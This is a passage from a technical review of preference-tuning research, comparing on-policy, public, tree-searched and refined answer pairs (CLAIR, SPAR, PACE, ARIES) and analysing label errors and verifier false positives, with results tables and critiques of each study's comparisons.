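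An answer that $\pi_0$ never gives contributes nothing to the sum, so the estimate in effect assigns it a reward of zero. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0. A good policy averages −0.1 and uses only answers in the logs. A bad one averages −0.7 because 60% of its answers are absent from the logs and worth −1 each. The estimate for both is −0.1. Neither more data nor clipping large weights helps, because the error is bias, not random noise.

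Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle unsupported answers. Developers can forbid these answers, which makes the estimate unbiased but also excludes any good ones. They can fill in the missing rewards with either the lowest possible value or a model's prediction, though the prediction works only as well as the model generalises. Or they can limit the probability that the new policy puts on unsupported answers.

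In tests on image classification and credit-card data, limiting the probability of unsupported answers worked well, while forbidding them worked poorly. On the image task, accuracy under such a limit fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported answers rose from 43% to 81%. That task has only ten possible labels, and a label missing from the logs for one image may appear for a similar image, so gaps in the logs do much less harm there than in text generation.

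They also found a way to detect the problem. The expected average of the weights, plus the new policy's probability of giving an unsupported answer, equals 1. So if the weights average 0.7 over a large log, about 30% of the new policy's answers lie outside the source's support. The check is impractical for whole texts. If the rarest supported answer has a probability of one in a million, their bound requires about $2\times10^{14}$ examples to estimate the unsupported share within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

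Only new samples can show how good an unsupported answer is. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) therefore learn from the logs where they can and explore online only the actions that the logs lack. The proposal to sample two answers and revise one only when both fail is similar, since it uses search only for prompts on which the policy's own samples contain no solution.

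## Experiments on tree-searched and independently sampled pairs

The coverage theorems don't predict how much the source of the pairs matters in a real model. Experiments can measure this, but the effect is hard to isolate because changing the source usually changes other things too, such as the quality of the answers, the gap between the two answers in a pair, the reliability of the labels and the amount of computation used.

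### Own answers and public answers over two rounds

In the one-round trial described earlier, Llama-3 gained more from its own answers and Zephyr gained more from public ones. Sun and colleagues also ran a second round in every combination and added a third model, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. To create the own-answer pairs, the current policy wrote two answers to each of about 61,000 prompts and a small judge model chose the better one, so these pairs involve no search. The table gives the length-corrected win rates.

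| Training data, in order | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Public | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Public, then public | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Public, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then public | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained more from its own answers at every stage. Zephyr gained more from public answers at first, but after one round of training on them, its own answers added 12.5 points and further public answers only 3.0. Two rounds on its own answers left Zephyr slightly below its level after a single round on public answers. Phi-2 did better with public answers throughout, although its changes are barely distinguishable from noise. With 805 test prompts, a rate near 6% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points.

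Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing preference tuning into two stages. At first, the policy captures little of the judge's preferences, so training needs varied pairs. Later, it needs high-quality answers, and the policy's own samples are good enough by then.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. Zephyr didn't write these answers, but the two in each pair resemble each other, as they do in Zephyr's own pairs. Training on the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for the public ones. Since another model's samples did about as badly as Zephyr's own, sampling from the policy can't be what held Zephyr back in that round.

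After a round of training on public answers, training Zephyr on Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points to its length-corrected win rate, while training it on its own answers added 12.5. This comparison is the closest the study comes to isolating the benefit of on-policy data, since Llama-3's answers were probably at least as good as Zephyr's at that point. Without the length correction, however, the two trained models' win rates were almost identical, at 37.0% and 36.9%.

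Several other explanations fit the reversal as well as the two-stage explanation does. Sun and colleagues measured variety by the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, which reflects how unlike the two answers in a pair are but is a poor measure of variety across the dataset. The public answers came from many models of different strengths, while each pair of Zephyr's own answers was sampled at a low temperature. A judge can more easily rank two answers that differ clearly, so the public pairs may have had more reliable labels. They also contained good answers that Zephyr would rarely have sampled, the missing solutions discussed in the previous section. Answer length may also have played a part, because Zephyr initially wrote very short answers. One round on the public pairs more than doubled their average length, while a round on its own answers increased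 it by about half, and the length correction may not remove every benefit of writing fuller answers.

Sun and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between the sources. The judge compares the policy's answers with public ones on 2,000 prompts, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. Llama-3's own answers won 62% of these comparisons and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% before training and 66% after the public round. The rule picked the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table, which points to a simpler account than a theory of stages: a policy learns more from the source with the better answers. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round on its own answers, which by then won 58% of the comparisons, though training on public answers still helped more. The small judge may have been wrong about which source was better, since GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's answers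 only 46% of the time in the same kind of comparison.

Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, started with win rates below 6% and did better with public answers in every comparison. When SLiC-HF replaced DPO as the preference loss, Llama-3 and Zephyr again did better with opposite sources in the first round, but by smaller margins. In one SLiC-HF run, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own answers after public ones, an order that had worked well with DPO.

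### Pairs that mix two sources

Chosen and rejected answers can also come from different sources. In mathematics, the chosen answer is often a correct solution from a dataset, and the rejected one is the model's own wrong attempt. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared this pairing with three alternatives on MATH.

For the own-answer pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote 8 solutions to each problem, and GPT-4, which could see the correct solution, selected the best and the worst. Yan and colleagues dropped problems on which all 8 were about equally good or bad, leaving 5,826 pairs. The outside alternatives were the dataset's solutions for the chosen answers and answers from a weaker model, Qwen, for the rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions to new problems. The table shows the share that received full marks, which required a correct answer with complete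 working.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Only the 33B column tests strictly on-policy data, because the 13B model trained on the larger model's answers. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write so similarly that this hardly matters. In the 33B column, neither mixture of sources improved on the untrained model. But pairs made entirely of outside answers did almost as well as pairs of the model's own answers, and the 0.9-point gap is within sampling error. If correct answers with little working also count, the two are almost level, at 54.6% and 54.8%. The results therefore don't support a general rule that outside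 answers do harm.

The earlier analysis of labels that depend on the source suggests why mixtures might fail. When a dataset solution always beats the policy's own attempt, training penalises everything typical of the policy's writing, including its good features. Training on pairs where both answers come from other sources contrasts two styles that aren't the policy's, and may leave its own style largely unchanged. That would explain the 33B results but not the 13B ones, where pairs from other sources did worst.

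The comparison also changes more than the source of the answers. GPT-4 checked both sides of the own-answer pairs against the correct solution. In the other pairs, Qwen's answers were rejected only because Qwen wrote them, so some may have been right. Grading also affects the comparison if the dataset's solutions skip steps, because a model that learns to write like them will lose marks for incomplete working even when its results are correct.

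### Extreme pairs and random pairs

The standard pair in iterative DPO is the best and worst of several samples. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) tested whether this selection helps. The starting model wrote six answers per prompt, and a reward model scored them. One setting paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The other paired two of the six at random, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer. Both settings used the same prompts, samples and reward model, so this comparison isolates the effect of selection better than any other described here.

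Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO did better on the random pairs in multiple cases, which they describe as contrary to popular belief. They don't present this as a general rule, but it shows that more selection isn't reliably better, even when every answer comes from the policy. One possible reason is that best-and-worst pairs include fewer middling answers. An answer of median quality appears in them only three sixteenths as often as in random pairs. Another is that choosing the highest-scoring of six answers partly selects for answers the reward model overrates. Random pairs also need only two samples per prompt.

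The same experiments also compared training on the model's own answers with training on outside ones. They tested each method in six data settings, with or without first training the model to imitate the dataset's chosen answers. On UltraFeedback, whose answers were worse than the starting models' own, most methods did best with the model's own answers. On Magpie-Air, whose answers came from a stronger model, most did best with the dataset's answers. This agrees with the simple reading of Sun and colleagues' results.

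The strength of the KL penalty also matters. Matrenok and colleagues' own method fits a target for each answer separately, without comparing pairs. It worked better on the policy's own answers with $\beta=0.1$, but better on the stronger model's answers with $\beta=0.003$. This is plausibly because good answers from elsewhere are useful only if the policy can move far enough to produce them. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such weak penalties work well on narrow tasks but may be unstable in larger training pipelines.

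### Training on pairs from tree search

Xie and colleagues started from Mistral-7B after supervised training on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then repeated the cycle described earlier, training the policy with DPO on pairs of steps from its own tree search.

As mentioned earlier, they softened each label according to the visit counts. With $N_w$ visits to the chosen step and $N_l$ to the rejected one, the loss on the pair is

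$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}$$

where $\beta h$ is the gap in implicit reward between the two steps. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

$$\beta h=\log\frac{N_w}{N_l}$$

With 9 visits against 1, the ideal gap is 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite ideal gap. Even this softened target is extreme. At $\beta=0.1$, reaching it would multiply the odds of the chosen step over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, while a network trained as in AlphaZero would be trained towards odds of 9 to 1. The softening can also reverse a label. The program chooses the step with the higher value, and if that step has fewer visits, $\alpha$ exceeds one half and the loss favours the other step.

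Xie and colleagues compared the full method with two variants. One always searched with the initial policy. The other sampled whole answers from the updated policy and paired them, using similar correctness checks and comparable computation. They tested on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, and three multiple-choice question sets: ARC-Challenge (science), SciQ (science), and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). SciQ wasn't used in training.

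| Training pairs | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% | 80.8% |
| Tree search, initial policy | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Whole answers, updated policy | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% | 87.6% |
| Tree search, updated policy | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 88.5% |
| Tree search, updated policy, with correct solutions | 81.8% | 34.7% | – | – | – |

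Searching with the updated policy raised accuracy by 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.3 on CommonsenseQA. Part of this gain may come from the amount of data, because the updated-policy run used 47.8% of the available multiple-choice training data and the initial-policy run only 19.2%. In mathematics, the gain was under 1 point. Xie and colleagues point out that the initial policy had already been trained on these problems, so its searches were good from the start.

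The comparison between tree search and whole answers is better balanced, since the two multiple-choice runs used 47.8% and 45.6% of the data. Tree search led by about 1 point on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and SciQ and trailed by 0.7 on MATH. Gaps this small could easily change in a repeated run, especially since accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose and fell in cycles during training. Only the 11.7-point lead on CommonsenseQA is large, but the two runs differ in several ways at once. Tree search yields a pair at every depth, both steps in a pair follow the same prefix, and the search estimates a step's quality from what follows it.

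Adding correct solutions to the search on MATH had a bigger effect than replacing whole answers with trees. The share of accurate labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and test accuracy rose by 2.5 points. This suggests label quality limited the method on hard problems. But the solutions also exposed the policy to reasoning steps it might never have sampled, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

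Training on reasoning steps hurt performance on some questions. When Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to answer without written reasoning, it scored 79.3% on CommonsenseQA, higher than any of the tree-search runs. One question from a similar test was what increases in the atmosphere as the rainforest is cut down. The initial model correctly answered carbon. The model trained on tree search output that felled trees release carbon dioxide, then that this would make plants grow and produce more oxygen, and it chose oxygen.

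The experiments also compared training with using more computation when the model is run. On SciQ, taking the most common result among many sampled answers levelled off at around 84%, while the trained policy reached 88.6% with one answer. On MATH, the model could already exceed 35% with repeated sampling, while the policy trained without correct solutions stayed near 32.2% with one answer.

### Shared prefixes with matched pairs

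In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) controlled for label quality and the number of pairs. They generated about 48,000 prompts, each asking for a text that meets four to six of 23 constraints. One prompt asks for a graduation speech with seven words in bold, exactly three exclamation marks and a one-sentence summary at the end. A program can check each constraint, so it can score any answer without a reward model.

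Kim and colleagues sampled 64 independent answers to each prompt from the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used the policy to run a tree search up to 5 levels deep, with 4 candidate continuations at each prefix and 4 trial completions of each candidate. To form a pair from the tree, they took two candidates that followed the same prefix and used a complete answer from each. They matched the two kinds of data on how many constraints the chosen and rejected answers met. In one setting, every chosen answer met four constraints and every rejected answer met three. They also matched the number of pairs and the number of distinct prompts.

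This gave 16 comparisons across the training prompts with four and five constraints. Each trained model was then tested on IFEval, a public benchmark whose constraints a program can check, and on three harder sets with four, five or six constraints per prompt. An answer passed only if it met every constraint. The averages below, in percentage points, are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Tree search ahead | Average lead, all settings | Lead where every pair differs by one constraint | Lead in the other settings |
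|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 11 of 16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Four constraints | 14 of 16 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Five constraints | 14 of 16 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Six constraints | 14 of 16 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Tree-searched pairs have a small but fairly consistent advantage, which is greatest when the two answers are almost equally good. Shared prefixes may explain this. Two independent answers that differ only in whether they meet one constraint will still differ in most of their wording, and the label doesn't identify which difference it was based on. A shared prefix removes many of the irrelevant differences. When one answer is much better than the other, the label is informative enough without a shared prefix.

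Another comparison by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained models to imitate only the chosen answers from two of the datasets. Averaged over the four tests, models that imitated tree-search answers scored 0.3 points lower than those that imitated independently sampled answers. When DPO used the full pairs from the same datasets, tree search was 1.6 points ahead. So the tree's chosen answers were no better to learn from by themselves, and the benefit came from how they were paired.

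The gap in quality between the two answers mattered more than whether they shared a prefix. In one series of independently sampled pairs, every chosen answer met three constraints. The trained model scored 79.0% on IFEval when the rejected answers met none of them, and 74.6% when they met two. Tree-search pairs showed the same pattern. Mixing large and small gaps raised the score in one series from 78.5%, with large gaps alone, to 80.0%, but made no improvement in another. That may help reconcile these results with those of Matrenok and colleagues, because random pairs contain a mixture of gaps.

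Matching the datasets made the comparison fair, but it hid the fact that tree search naturally produced more pairs with small gaps between the two answers, which were less useful, while independent sampling produced more with large gaps. Kim and colleagues also didn't give both methods the same amount of compute, and they doubt that the gain usually justifies the extra compute and complexity of tree search. More independent samples might not have matched tree search, though, because performance stopped improving at around 32 samples per prompt.

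The experiment also can't separate the effect of sharing a prefix from the effect of searching for one, because the tree-searched pairs involve both. An alternative that needs less compute is to cut an ordinary answer at a random point, let the policy finish it several times, and pair the completions. If that worked equally well, developers could get the benefit of shared prefixes without search or the prefix mismatch it introduces.

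Harder training prompts didn't help, even on harder tests. With independently sampled pairs that all differed by three constraints, training on four-constraint prompts gave 14.3% on the six-constraint test, and training on six-constraint prompts gave 12.3%. For tree search, the corresponding scores were 14.4% and 14.5%. A main reason to search is to get good answers to prompts that the policy usually fails, but in these trials training on such prompts worked no better than training on easier ones.

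### Tree search in large-scale training

The experiments above used models with at most 33 billion parameters, and the tree-search experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. It had the model divide its reasoning into steps, used a trained value model to guide the search, and trained both models on the resulting solutions before searching again. The training used the solutions themselves, with no rejected answers, so it was not preference tuning.

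They blamed two difficulties. First, a text can continue in vastly more ways at each point than a chess game can, and when they limited how far the search could extend each prefix, the model tended to get stuck in local optima. Second, the search depended on the value model, and they found it hard to train one that judged individual steps accurately. They concluded that tree search can improve answers at inference time, given a good value model, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remained a major challenge.

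Xie and colleagues and Kim and colleagues largely avoided the second difficulty because they could check finished answers against known results or with a program, so their gains are weak evidence about tasks where another model has to judge unfinished work. DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained mainly by reinforcement learning on complete answers that the current policy sampled independently.

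## Experiments on refined pairs

The argument for refined pairs is that the two answers differ only where it matters. Tree-searched pairs share a prefix, which removes irrelevant differences only before the split, while a careful revision can also leave the text after the error unchanged.

Replacing samples with revisions may also move the chosen answers further from the policy and change how often the labels are wrong. Few experiments vary only one of these factors.

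### Irrelevant differences within a pair

Cheng and colleagues, who developed SPAR, built preference pairs to test how irrelevant differences affect training. One task was to write a letter a given number of times, such as twelve a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected answers always had the wrong number of lowercase letters. The chosen answers were lowercase in one dataset and uppercase in a second. The model trained on the second dataset quickly learned to write capitals, but it became less accurate at the task than the model trained on the first. Capitals are an extreme example of the stylistic habits discussed earlier, because in the second dataset they appear in every chosen answer and no rejected one.

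In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Accuracy rose when the chosen answer was the same story with both sentences in place. When the chosen answer was a different story, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, even though the irrelevant difference now varied from pair to pair. However, Cheng and colleagues made these chosen answers by attaching the required sentences to another story, so incoherent text may have caused some of the drop.

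D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, ran a similar test on realistic answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, improved each answer while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one, a method they call CLAIR. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo also wrote new answers to the same prompts without seeing Llama's. In both datasets the rejected answers came from Llama and the chosen ones from GPT-4-turbo, and Llama gave the chosen answers a low probability. The datasets differed mainly in how similar the two answers in a pair were, with 43% of tokens shared in the revised pairs and 24% in the others.

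A further dataset paired Llama's own answers with each other, and another paired public answers with each other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on each dataset with DPO and with APO-zero, their own loss, which separately raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

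| Training pairs | DPO, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Two of Llama's answers | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Two public answers | −0.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.3 |

Revisions beat new answers by at least 5 points in every column. This is the best evidence that closeness within a pair matters, because the same two models wrote the answers in both datasets. A model that only imitated the new answers gained 2.7 points on the August test, while one that imitated the revisions gained 0.9, so the harm came from contrasting the new answers with Llama's own. Similarly, in the tree-search experiment of Kim, Goyal and colleagues, the benefit came from how the answers were paired.

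Revised pairs did not reliably beat pairs of Llama's own answers, however. With DPO, models trained on revised pairs scored 2.2 points lower on the June test and level on the August one. They did better only with APO-zero, by 2 to 3 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues highlight a gain of 7.65 points for CLAIR, but this comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by score on the test itself, so the averages are a safer guide.

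The smallest revision is not always the best, either. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they disliked in 277 answers and give reasons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, then revised the answers one passage at a time, producing 1,303 successive edits. An automated judge compared the trained models on 138 new prompts, and the table gives their Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 180 points means winning about 74% of comparisons.

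| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1376 |
| Draft and its first edit | 277 | 1435 |
| Draft and the full revision | 277 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, a subset | 277 | 1602 |
| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1629 |

Human judges ranked the methods in nearly the same order on a smaller set of prompts. First edits are as small as the other single edits but did much worse, perhaps because they correct only the earliest flaw in an answer. The edits therefore need to cover the full range of flaws.

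The comparison with ranked samples is less even. The models that learned from revisions had first trained to imitate the full revisions, although this alone didn't raise the rating. CH-Wang and colleagues also chose different losses, using DPO for the ranked samples and a variant of APO for the revisions, because DPO could fail badly on successive edits.

### Tree search over revisions

In SPAR, one copy of the model, the actor, answers prompts that contain several constraints. Another copy, the refiner, judges whether each answer meets them by taking a majority vote over five verdicts. If an answer fails, the refiner writes several revisions, judges them, and revises those that fail, until one passes or the search reaches its limit of 15. The passing revision becomes the chosen answer, and the actor's original becomes the rejected one. After each round, the actor trains with DPO on about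 5,000 such pairs, and the refiner trains to imitate its own successful revisions and majority verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds. The table gives average scores on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. In self-rewarding, the policy ranks its own independent samples. In SELF, the model revises its answers and learns to imitate the revisions, without using rejected answers.

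| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 57.5 |
| SPAR's actor before the first round | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| Self-rewarding | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 74.0 |
| SPAR | 81.8 | 75.5 |

SPAR beat self-rewarding by 2.5 points on Llama and 8.1 on Mistral. SELF also beat self-rewarding by much of this margin, especially on Mistral, which suggests that the revisions were useful even without contrasting them with drafts. But on FollowBench, a benchmark with more subjective constraints, SELF scored below self-rewarding on both models, while SPAR still scored highest.

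Cheng and colleagues found that Llama met every constraint on 78.0% of IFEval prompts with the full SPAR method, 76.0% when they removed only the tree search, and 75.4% when they removed refinement. They suggest that without the search, SPAR obtains fewer pairs and loses the hard prompts, which need several attempts at revision. The ablation therefore doesn't separate the effect of the pairs' quality from the effect of their number.

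Another weakness of the comparison with self-rewarding is that SPAR used more training data from a stronger model, GPT-4o-Mini. Before the first round, the actor learned from GPT-4o-Mini's answers, and the refiner learned from its judgements and revisions. The self-rewarding model received the same answers and judgements but not the revisions. Llama-3 70B skipped this stage and still improved from 83.4 to 86.1, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o-Mini's data, but Cheng and colleagues didn't run self-rewarding at that size. SPAR's loss also includes a small term for imitating the chosen answers.

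The difference in similarity between refined and independently sampled pairs was also smaller than one would expect from the argument for refinement. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the two answers in a pair had an average similarity of 0.90 for refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled pairs.

SPAR is even weaker where the refiner judges its own work. In a test on 200 held-out failed answers, the third-round refiner rated 90.5% of its own revisions correct, but only 71.0% of GPT-4o-Mini's. GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of each model's revisions.

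Part of this gap comes from the search. When the refiner wrote a single revision without searching, it accepted 65.0% of the revisions and GPT-4o accepted 69.5%. Tree search raised the refiner's acceptance rate by 25.5 points but GPT-4o's by only 9.5. A search that stops when the judge accepts an answer can return bad answers that the judge accepts by mistake, as well as good ones. If GPT-4o is right, at least an eighth of the revisions that pass the refiner's check still break the instructions.

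### Correcting failures instead of sampling more

In mathematics, answers can be checked independently against a known result. Rao and colleagues propose PACE as an alternative to sampling many answers. The policy attempts each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, the problem is not used. If both are wrong, the policy receives a failed attempt and the correct result and writes a new solution. It is prompted not to explain what was wrong with the attempt, which should prevent openings like the one in the pens example, where the revision denied a claim nobody had made.

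As a further check, the program removes the correction's final answer and has the policy complete the solution from the remaining reasoning. If the policy reaches the right result, the correction becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is the failed attempt to which the policy assigns the higher probability.

The baseline samples $N$ answers and pairs a random correct one with a random incorrect one. Each method ran for four rounds of 40,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

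| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.4 |
| 4 samples | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| 8 samples | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.0 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |
| PACE | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 57.5 ± 0.3 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

On Llama, PACE clearly beats 16 samples, but its range overlaps that of 2 samples. On the Qwen models, its range overlaps that of 16 samples. The firmest result is that PACE took between a fifth and a quarter of the processing time of 16 samples.

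The number of pairs shows roughly how much refinement contributed. PACE's ordinary pairs are like those from 2 samples, so any extra pairs should be mostly corrections. On Llama, PACE produced 6,197 pairs and 2 samples produced 5,246, so only about 15% of PACE's pairs were refined. On Qwen3-4B the totals were 10,717 and 3,479, so about two thirds were refined. PACE therefore compares best with 16 samples on Llama, the model that had the smallest share of refined pairs. The Qwen models are a better test of refinement, and adding corrections to 2 samples improved their results by 0.8 and 0.9 points.

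Larger $N$ also meant more training. On Llama, 16 samples yielded 16,241 pairs, so the policy took about 2.6 times as many steps as it did with PACE. Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,000 pairs for every method. Accuracy was 21.3% with 2 or 4 samples and 21.4% with 8 or 16, which does not match their statement that 4 samples did better than 2 and that performance fell again at 16. Since larger searches did not lower accuracy when the amount of data was equal, the decline in the main results may come from longer training. PACE scored 21.9% with 5,000 pairs, a small lead reported without error ranges.

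Other results favour sampling. After one round on Llama, 16 samples gave 21.5% and PACE gave 19.8%, and PACE pulled ahead only later. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B with thinking mode off, accuracy after one round rose steadily from 33.7% with 2 samples to 36.3% with 16, while PACE reached 34.1%. With thinking on, PACE and 8 samples tied at 40.6%, ahead of 16 samples at 39.9%.

The ablations on Llama suggest that poor corrections are worse than none. Without refinement, accuracy was 21.7%. It fell to 21.0% when Rao and colleagues kept the corrections but dropped the final check, and to 18.0% when the policy was given the correct result but not the failed attempt. Without a failed attempt to repair, the policy may invent steps that lead to the known result. Replacing the failed attempts with random rejected answers gave 19.8%, which fits the argument for close pairs. These drops are surprisingly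 large for a change that affects so few pairs, and they too have no error ranges.

### False positives and other label errors

A verifier that compares only final results will accept faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. In their first proposition, Rao and colleagues argue that large searches make such false positives more common. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a sampled solution is truly correct and $\varepsilon$ the probability that an incorrect one passes. The share of false positives among passing solutions is then

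$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, this share is 2% on problems the policy solves half the time and 66% on problems it solves once in 100 tries. Nobody knows $\alpha$ for a given problem, but a single pass in $N$ attempts suggests that it is low. Rao and colleagues assume that every value of $\alpha$ is equally likely beforehand, update on one pass in $N$ attempts, and prove that the expected share rises with $N$. The integral works out to

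$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi]=\frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, this is 4% for $N=2$ and 24% for $N=16$.

The result applies only to problems with a single passing solution. Easier problems in the same dataset have a lower false-positive rate, however many samples the developer draws. The proof also shows that, for a given $N$, the expected share of false positives falls as the number of passes rises. Developers could therefore use a large $N$ to avoid false positives by drawing 16 samples and keeping only problems with several passes.

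Rao and colleagues checked the prediction on solutions by Qwen3-8B that had passed the verifier. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Three people with doctorates in mathematics divided the judging of 100 solutions per group, without knowing which group each solution came from. They rejected 28% of solutions when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors.

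When two language models judged 1,000 solutions per group, the rates of false positives followed the same trend but were much lower. They were 12%, 18% and 24% with one model, and 7%, 10% and 13% with the other. A pipeline that relies on a model to find false positives may therefore miss most of them.

Rao and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate among PACE's corrections, though they acknowledge in one case study that corrections can still contain minor logical errors. Checking the corrections' final results is a weak test, because the policy was given the correct result. Asking the policy to finish the solution from its own reasoning is a better test, but a policy that wrote a faulty argument may also accept it.

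The test with deliberate label errors gives some indirect evidence. Rao and colleagues replaced the correct result with 0 for 20% of the problems and trained Llama for four rounds. The table also gives the noise hit rate, which is how often a method found an answer matching the false label.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Noise hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
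| 16 samples | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The hit rate supports the first proposition and suggests that PACE's check stops most attempts to justify a false result. But a plausible wrong number would be harder to detect than a result of 0, which is often absurd.

Accuracy doesn't follow the hit rate. Sampling twice gave the fewest false matches but by far the worst final accuracy. Rao and colleagues blame a shortage of training pairs, but the false labels reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, which can hardly explain a drop to 12.7% accuracy. Sampling 16 times gave the most false matches but the highest accuracy in rounds 2 and 3, and fell behind PACE only in round 4. With one reported run per method, the test shows that false labels enter the data more often with large $N$, but not that they caused the differences in accuracy.

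Pipelines can also introduce errors by always labelling the revision as better. In *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B both to answer directly and to improve its earlier answers. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer and revised it three times. One version of the method always preferred the last revision to the first answer, while the other used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the four. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark, when answering without revision, was 28.4% for the first version and 45.0% for the second.

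The earlier analysis of labels fixed by source predicts a loss from always choosing the revision. The 16.6-point gap overstates that loss, since the reward model also added outside judgement and chose from four answers instead of two. But revisions can be worse than drafts. After ordinary supervised training, three rounds of revision lowered the model's length-corrected win rate from 15.9% to 13.8%, and ARIES needed special training before revision helped.

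Zeng, Cui and colleagues also replaced the revisions with independent samples, with the reward model as judge, and obtained lower scores overall. Both versions used the same kind of labels, so this is some evidence that the revisions themselves helped. However, ARIES also trains on a second loss that teaches revision, and actual revisions may suit that loss better.

### Distance from the policy

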